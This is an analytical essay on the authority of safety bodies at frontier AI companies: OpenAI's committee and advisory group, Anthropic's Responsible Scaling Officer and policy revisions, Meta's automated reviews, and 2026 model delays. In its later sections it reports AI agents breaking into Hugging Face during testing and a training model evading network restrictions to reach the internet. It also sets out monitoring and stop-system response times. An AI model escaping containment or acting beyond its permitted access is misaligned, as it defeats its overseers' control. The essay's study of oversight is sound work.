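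A reasonable case for this arrangement is that one accountable person makes the decision and a divided panel cannot hold up an urgent fix. The group's advice also has some force. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities, so a chief executive who rejected a finding that the safeguards were inadequate would have to argue that the group had misjudged them. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to overrule the group quietly. But the framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public that leadership rejected the group's advice.

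The committee and the board rank above leadership. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated this part of the framework to include the committee's own power to halt a release. The omission has some legal significance because the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026 refers readers to this older text for details of how it governs deployment.

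The committee depends heavily on others for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee would also meet regularly with people from the safety teams. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, the committee will tend to approve what leadership recommends unless a tester tells it something leadership left out. The framework does not explicitly give the advisory group a right to appeal to the committee.

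It would help the committee to have its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial, but those people work for the company the committee oversees. Under the California agreement, the nonprofit can ask the company for the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, it may be because the nonprofit's board hasn't insisted on getting them.

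The review process also fails if a launch skips it. In the same lawsuit, Elon Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The model dates from 2023, before the committee existed. But Murati's sworn account of a false assurance about another review makes the allegation harder to dismiss, and a committee that relies on leadership's briefings could be misled in the same way.

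### How the committee has used its power

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the restructuring agreements. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Days later, O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases" until the company had taken certain precautions. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

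He gave a fuller answer on 12 May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

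Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company blog post because he was under oath. It also directly answers Weissman's objection. Between the committee's redesign and the testimony, OpenAI launched at least seven models, along with other products. Two formal requests in that time are not negligible, and a purely decorative committee would probably have made none.

Still, Kolter had reason to present the committee as active, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Testifying under oath made lying risky, but Kolter didn't have to volunteer how long each delay lasted or how often the committee had doubts and stayed silent. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait over a biological risk would each count as one request.

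The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Leadership may have accepted the committee's authority even when a delay hurt the business, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did it little harm. It would help to know whether either delayed launch was as urgent for leadership as GPT-4o's. Kolter used the word "request," while California's text lets the committee "require" precautions. This adds to the uncertainty because a company can refuse a request more easily than an order.

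Anyone who took Kolter's refusal to answer in his November 2025 interview as proof that the committee had never acted may have been wrong. If either formal request came before that interview, he was withholding news that would have made OpenAI look better, which Grossman's apple seller would never do. A general rule of confidentiality would easily explain this, because a chair who announces good news one year will find it harder to keep quiet about bad news the next.

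The committee's role in the events of summer 2026 is harder to trace. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so there was no release to halt. The approval right might still have applied, since the committee oversees safety in model development as well as deployment. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

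It is also unclear what part the committee played in September, when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the decision to concerns its researchers had raised. If leadership accepted the researchers' advice, the committee had nothing to veto. The delay would then be a good sign of the researchers' authority but would reveal little about the committee's.

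### Two readings of an unused veto

A committee with a veto may go years without using it. The veto may work as a deterrent, leading product managers to fix weak safeguards before the final review. Or members may be afraid to use it, because it could start a fight with the chief executive or because they doubt the rest of the board would support them. OpenAI's directors have some reason for caution, since the board that fired Altman in November 2023 had to take him back within days.

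Both explanations predict the same number of vetoes, so counting vetoes cannot distinguish between them. Suppose two companies each launch 20 models in a year, and testers find a serious problem in eight of them.

| | Company where the veto deters | Company where nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious problem | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed before the committee's review | 6 | 1 |
| Approved on condition of a fix | 2 | 0 |
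| Launched with the problem unfixed | 0 | 7 |
| Vetoes | 0 | 0 |

The companies differ clearly in the middle rows, but an outsider who saw only the bottom row could not tell them apart. A useful public record would therefore count the problems testers found, the objections the advisory group raised, leadership's response to each, and the committee's conditional approvals. It should start from test results, because people eventually stop objecting at a company where objecting is pointless, and the low number of objections could then be mistaken for a sign of safe models.

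Conditional approvals are particularly informative because they show a committee changing a launch without stopping it. The "many other times" Kolter mentions sound similar. If a model really had to wait until the committee received its data, then OpenAI was treating approval as necessary, which fits the first explanation better than the second. But a company that knew outsiders were counting conditions could easily invent trivial ones, so each entry would need to include what changed and how many days the launch moved.

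OpenAI already has much of this record. Its framework commits it to documenting the reports that the advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Yearly totals would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold them. A better reason is that members may speak more freely if their disagreements stay private, but totals need not identify anyone. California's agreement also requires the corporation to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use this report to disclose when and how the committee had required precautions or delayed a model.

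### Meta's automated reviews

While OpenAI was giving a human committee more formal power, Meta was planning to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp, according to internal documents cited by NPR in May 2025. Until then, human reviewers had generally needed to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new or complex ones.

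These reviews covered issues such as privacy and harm to young users. They are only indirect evidence about the authority of the people who test whether Meta's frontier models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, although NPR found that Meta was considering automating some AI safety reviews too. Automation still clearly reduces the reviewers' formal authority. When a launch needs a person's approval, an overworked or doubtful reviewer can delay it by doing nothing, but once approval is automatic, that reviewer has to find out about the launch and step in. OpenAI's rule against filibusters puts its advisory group in a similar position.

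Automation could still make the remaining reviewers more effective. Someone who no longer has to approve hundreds of harmless changes has more time for the dangerous ones. Whether this happens depends on who decides that a change is low-risk. If the decision rests on the product team's own answers, the team has an incentive to describe its change as routine. Meta could test for this by having human reviewers recheck a random sample of automated approvals, and could publish how often they disagree.

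## Reporting lines: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the company's riskiest decisions about models. The officer's title comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. None of Anthropic's main competitors seems to have given one official as much written power over launches. But the two men known to have held the job were both co-founders with senior technical posts, and the policy does not specify whom the officer reports to.

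### The office and its holders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure the work gets enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible breaches and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

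The main document that the officer approves is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the company's models and write a draft, and colleagues comment on it. The report then goes to Amodei and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

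The policy appears to require both Amodei and the officer to agree, so the officer could block a launch by refusing to sign. However, it has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer or can dismiss him. If Amodei can replace an officer who refuses, the veto depends on Amodei choosing not to do so. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy expect this kind of promise to fail when the stakes are highest.

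Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's chief technology officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer until Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. An undated online profile, *Jared Kaplan*, gives October 2024 as the start of his term, and no later change seems to be public.

As chief science officer, Kaplan presumably answers to Amodei. Anthropic promises in the policy that staff can report a breach to at least one executive "who does not report to" the officer, which implies that some executives do. Holden Karnofsky reported to Kaplan in early 2025 and was working on the policy, according to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The people who draft, enforce and approve the policy are therefore unusually close to one another.

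### A founder who approves his own company's research

A high-ranking officer is hard to ignore. If Kaplan refused to approve a model, Amodei would have to overrule a co-founder whose resignation in protest would greatly damage the company. Kaplan would also be hard to mislead about what a model can do, whereas a compliance officer from outside the field might have to take the researchers' word for it.

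The same background makes Kaplan less independent. A chief science officer wants the next model to be good and to arrive soon, but Kaplan also has to judge whether his own colleagues' work is too dangerous to release. He probably shares most of Amodei's views about the race with other companies, since they started Anthropic together. He also has another demanding job, and an officer short of time might approve whatever his staff recommend.

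The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) recommends that a bank's chief risk officer not hold another senior management post or run a business line. The worry is that an officer with a second job will be lenient about risks that help them succeed in it. An AI company has a better reason than a bank to combine the roles, because fewer people understand the risks, but that reason weakens as the company hires more people who do.

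Authority that depends on a founder's standing can also disappear quickly, as it did for OpenAI's Superalignment team when Sutskever fell out with Altman. An officer with a fixed term and a right to address the board would depend less on a good relationship with the chief executive.

There appears to be no public case of the Responsible Scaling Officer refusing to approve a model, which is weak evidence either way about whether the officer has real authority.

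### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, the officer could cite firm rules. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to pause training a model if it became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had. If no stopgap was good enough, it promised to withdraw a released model or delete the stored copy of a model it could not secure. Amodei could have disputed a finding that safeguards were inadequate. But once he accepted it, he would have had to stop, break the policy or ask the board to change it.

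Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. A finding that safeguards fall short now goes into a Risk Report, which weighs the risks against the benefits of continuing. The officer still has to approve the report, but to get a pause he has to persuade the company that the risks outweigh the benefits.

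Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing while others continued would not make the world safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics reply that the pledge to stop was the point of the policy. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described the original commitment as a promise to stop building AI tools if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Such a promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep.

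The old pledge was weaker than this description suggests. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the U.S. government to regulate. Version 3.0 applied that reasoning to the whole policy.

The new text still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about other companies to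 tell whether either situation applies.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause for any reason it thought appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But the company's leadership decides whether to pause, and an officer cannot require Amodei to do so.

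| Decision | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a risk assessment and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and officer, who tell the board and the trust before going ahead | Chief executive and officer, who tell the board and the trust after approving | As in 3.0 |
| Going ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks | A change to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust | The board and the trust must both approve | As in 3.0 |
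| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | No such reports | Anthropic chooses after consulting the board and the trust | The trust must approve the choice |
| Changing the policy | Chief executive and officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | As in 2.2 | As in 2.2 |

The first row shows that the board lost a chance to object. Under version 2.2 the directors heard about a decision to deploy before it was too late to oppose it, whereas version 3.0 lets Amodei and the officer approve a report and inform the directors promptly afterwards. Risk Reports also no longer accompany each new model, so Anthropic can launch a model between reports without any duty under the policy to tell the directors first. They may well hear about it informally, but Anthropic could more easily skip an informal notice than a required one when it is in a hurry.

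The second row shows a gain, because Amodei and the officer can no longer decide alone when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its competitors are doing. But the trigger is weak, because Version 3.0 does not name anyone to judge whether the argument about competitors "plays a major role". Presumably, the two people who approve the report decide whether they need further permission.

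Two smaller changes affected the officer and his staff. Under version 2.2, the officer could order a full assessment of a model at his own discretion, and could limit further training when a model was just below a dangerous threshold. Neither power appears in version 3.0. That version did require "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. Anthropic described the April revision, which dealt with this feedback, as mostly clarification. Still, a reviewer who must be kept separate from the report's writers is better protected than a colleague they ask for comments.

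### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is over the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company designed it to gain, over time, the right to elect a majority of the directors. All three advised Anthropic on the design, so they are good sources on how the trust is meant to work, but they are not neutral about whether it works that way.

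Version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, gave the trust a more direct role in safety. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The briefings and reviews make the trust less dependent on Amodei and the officer for information. However, Anthropic still proposes the reviewers and may keep private any review the trust requests.

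The trust did not have a majority on Anthropic's board in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and that the fourth was vacant. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred shareholders' seat. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so his side would have won if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a launch and the other three had supported it. Filling the vacancy would give the trust's directors a four-to-three majority.

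The trustees' backgrounds are also disputed. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the U.S. Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported a further appointment in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

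He is probably right that few of these people could spot a flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities, but they may not need to if they can bring in reviewers who can. Bernanke also knows from experience how institutions behave when everyone is making money and the risks are hard to see. A bigger problem is that the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check when or how others can override the trust. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the trust will elect most directors after the company lists its shares, although the founders' company will control just over half the votes on most other matters.

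### How a complaint reaches the board

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name, to the officer or to someone else on a list that must include an executive outside his reporting line. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic then investigates, corrects any problems it finds and keeps a record. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the investigation did not support, and must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that poses a serious safety risk.

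Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports went to the officer, and he told the board about them. An officer who wanted to protect his own research could have described a complaint as minor. The route has been better since version 3.0, because he is no longer the only channel and the board also hears about complaints that management dismissed. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they file a report.

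Employees can report breaches of the policy, but version 3.0 left fewer firm rules to breach. Under version 2.2, an employee could have reported a failure to pause training when the rules required it. Today Anthropic might make the same decision by judging that the benefits justified the risk, which an employee could dispute but not easily report as a violation. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised a way to raise wider concerns, such as the overall danger of its models. Version 3.4 has no such promise, but it requires Anthropic to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people.

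Version 3.0 also dropped version 2.2's commitment to periodically release information about internal reports of possible breaches. It requires Anthropic only to tell the board about them, and allows it to tell the public about serious ones. The best-known disclosures date from October 2024, when Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosures show that somebody was checking, but minor lapses are easy to admit, so they don't show how the company would handle a serious one.

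### Safety posts at the other companies

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its head of safety, Saachi Jain, who presumably reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, much as Kaplan is. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic is its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release without the chief executive's agreement.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review plans for dealing with a dangerous capability. Public documents don't make clear whether any of these bodies could stop a launch that Google's chief executive wanted. Google moved its AI responsibility team to the global affairs division, which put the team further from the people who train the models but may also have made it less dependent on them.

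Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the risk assessment and can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Meta does not appear to have a single official with the powers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. xAI does not seem to have publicly named anyone to succeed Jimmy Ba as head of both research and safety.

| Company | Main safety post or body | Whom it answers to | Also responsible for research? |
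|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably the chief executive | Yes |
| OpenAI | Head of safety; Safety Advisory Group | Presumably the vice president of research and safety; company leadership | The vice president is |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council and other councils | Company management | Unclear |
| Meta | A leadership team that approves models | Company management | Unclear |
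| xAI | None known since Ba left | Not public | Ba was |

None of the five companies is known to have a head of safety who reports directly to the board. Anthropic has the clearest written role, but it has also published the most detail about its arrangements. A competitor with a similar official but a less detailed policy would look worse in this table than it deserves.

### What banks suggest about reporting lines

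AI companies are too few and too new for anyone to measure whether reporting lines affect their safety. Banks have had chief risk officers for much longer, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested all the banks at once.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board with those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis, mostly in the form of smaller losses. More familiar signs of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant association with performance or were associated with worse performance.

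Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the risk officer's standing more broadly. They used public filings to build an index for about 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

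Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it, with tail risk measured as the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk the next. This timing makes it less likely that the link arose because banks strengthened their risk departments after doing well.

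Neither study proves that the arrangement itself protected the banks. A cautious board may give its risk officer a high salary and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case a reckless bank would gain little by copying the salary. The results also concern losses to the bank itself, which give its shareholders some reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so an AI company's shareholders have less reason to insist on one.

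At Anthropic, Kaplan would probably score well on rank and pay in Ellul and Yerramilli's index, but he appears to lack the direct line to the board that was associated with better results in Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's study. Neither study is much help in judging a risk officer who also leads research, since a bank's risk officer does not usually run its trading desk.

Outsiders can already find out whether an AI company has a named safety officer and, in some cases, which executive he answers to. Pay is harder to find out. Listed American companies, and those preparing to list, generally have to disclose pay for the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers, so Anthropic's pay ratio can be calculated only if Kaplan is in that group. Alphabet and Meta disclose pay for a similarly small group, which is unlikely to include whoever leads safety testing.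 Even if the figures are available, the ratio could mislead, because founders may take small salaries and hold large amounts of stock.

The board measures are partly available. OpenAI names the members of its Safety and Security Committee, so anyone can check their experience, but it doesn't publish how often they meet. Alphabet and Meta report how often their main board committees meet, but those committees cover risks across the whole company, from accounting to privacy. Anthropic could fill the most important gap by adding a few sentences to its policy on who appoints the officer, who can remove him, and whether he can take a disagreement with Amodei to the board.

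## Announced delays: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

About a dozen times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had stopped training, limited their staff's use of a model or held back a release for safety reasons. These delays are some of the best available evidence that safety teams have authority, if those teams caused them. But the companies usually say only that "we" decided. OpenAI did cite its researchers' concerns when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though "researchers" could mean people outside the safety teams. No source appears to name a safety team as the cause of any of the other delays.

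### An earlier delay, in July 2025

OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July Altman wrote on X that the company was postponing it to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take back the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people had them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

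Altman's reason for the delay, that the model needed extra tests, was a good one, because a company can add a filter to its own chatbot after launch but not to a copy on someone else's computer. Other explanations also fit. He had already moved the launch from June to later in the summer to give researchers more time. On the day he announced the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own. He did not say who had asked for the extra tests.

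OpenAI's announcements in 2026 also gave safety as the reason without saying who had pressed for the delay. Many announced delays to training or staff use that outsiders would not otherwise have noticed.

### OpenAI slows down in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model after incidents during long-running tasks. The same month, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then let jobs resume one at a time. Later it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning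 run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) summed this up in a caption as OpenAI halting frontier training, which overstates it. Smaller training runs continued. So did work on Astra, wherever it met the new security rules.

OpenAI had separately slowed Astra on 7 August, after tests could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

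Of OpenAI's delays in 2026, this one is the most clearly connected to safety testing. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model during development as well as at release, so the testers' result meant that OpenAI needed safeguards even before release. Leadership could have waited for firmer evidence before accepting this requirement, but did not. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

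OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been short. The company had launched it by 11 September, five weeks after slowing it down. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much the slowdown delayed the launch.

OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not quantify them. It does not say who decided on the pauses, though leadership makes the final decision under its framework. Security engineers may have had as much influence as the safety teams. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a cybersecurity conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

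Many research jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first, which reflects well on the safety teams' standing. In 2024, by contrast, its leadership had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute. The decision to move safety work first was partly practical, though, since the company needed alignment results before it could restart its largest run.

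### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

The September response seems slower than the rules OpenAI published in August required. Under those rules, when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September alert may have had a lower priority. If it had the highest priority, the people on call were supposed to stop the job and either hesitated or lacked a quick way to do it. The September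 response was still an improvement on June, when on-call staff saw a warning about OpenAI's agents and let the agents continue.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is 11 days. But according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" on the wider pause. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

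Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others. It added blocks at two independent layers of the network. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it also abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively.

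| | Open-weight model, July 2025 | Astra, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Most capable models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Release | Internal work that fell short of new security rules | Training of models intended for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and use with tools |
| How long | About 3 weeks | At most 5 weeks from slowdown to launch | 2 weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Between 6 and 11 days |
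| Trigger | Wish for more tests before an irreversible step | Cyber test results | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's results | A model in training reached the internet |
| Who decided | Altman announced it | Not stated; leadership has the final say | Not stated; leadership has the final say | Not stated; leadership has the final say |
| Cost | No figure | No figure | "Great cost", no figure | A competitive cost, no figure |
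| Fixes before work resumed | More safety tests | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two network blocks and more attack tests |
| What continued | Work on other models | Astra work that met the rules | Smaller training runs | ChatGPT and the developer service |

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

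The review before staff use is the more important addition. Once a model leaves the sealed research environment, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before 2026, public accounts of OpenAI's launch disputes were mostly about the last step, when a model was nearly finished and a competitor might be about to announce something. An objection made before staff start using a model faces less commercial pressure.

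OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. They could help a safety team by requiring researchers to show that a training run is safe, so that thin evidence counts against going ahead. Without a safety case, testers who want to stop a run have to show that it is dangerous, which is hard when they have had little time with the model. The advantage disappears if the people who want the run also judge whether the argument is good enough.

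The September accident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's existing safety case for that run, which assumed that the model could not access the live internet. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A more concrete change is the Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. This could give safety staff real power over a running job, provided they can issue the order without a research manager's consent.

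### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most capable at cyberattacks, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Amodei said in October that the company waited until it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Axios at the June launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the model.

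Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Later events suggest that such leads don't last. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, which it withheld from most customers for four of those months.

In February, the same month it first had Mythos, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It therefore chose to hold the model back while it was loosening its rules, which makes the delay better evidence of caution than compliance would be. A safety team that wanted the delay probably had to persuade leadership rather than just cite a rule.

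### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay proposing new laws for frontier AI and listing steps Anthropic had already taken. The steps included three delays, which news reports partly merged into one.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights against theft and improve the quality of its alignment work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Lotz's account is more convincing because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason for the release delay. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic paused general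 releases because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

In the third delay, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the passages that Johnson and Lotz report, Amodei did not say how long the limits lasted or which teams could still use the model.

The pretraining delay is the most interesting of the three. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted it, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January. Pretraining comes first, so delaying it probably pushes back every later stage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders could not know when the training was supposed to start, so this is also the easiest kind of delay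 to invent or exaggerate.

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. The wait will be easier to check than the pretraining delay because anyone with access to the company's records can compare the two dates.

| | Mythos, February to June | General releases, November | Staff use, by November | Pretraining, by November |
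|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Access for most customers | Launches of new frontier models | Full internal deployment of one model | The start of training the next model |
| How long | About 4 months | Until the classifiers improve | Not stated | At least 6 weeks |
| Trigger | Weak cyber safeguards | Weak misuse classifiers | Unfinished tests and controls | No incident; a precaution |
| Who decided | "We", in Amodei's account | "We", in Amodei's account | "We", in Amodei's account | "We", in Amodei's account |
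| Cost | Part of a lead of several months | Later launches, no figure | No figure | 6 weeks in a close race |
| Fixes before work resumed | Stronger cyber safeguards | Better classifiers, still in progress | Stronger monitoring and controls | Security and alignment, still in progress |
| What continued | Use by cyber-defence partners | Sales of existing models | Limited use by staff | Safety and security work |

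A harder problem with the Anthropic cases is that Amodei himself wants AI development to slow down. If he would have chosen these delays unprompted, they show that he is cautious but reveal little about what happens when a safety team disagrees with him. It would be more informative to know whether his safety staff wanted ten weeks and got six, or whether they persuaded him to delay when he wanted to go ahead.

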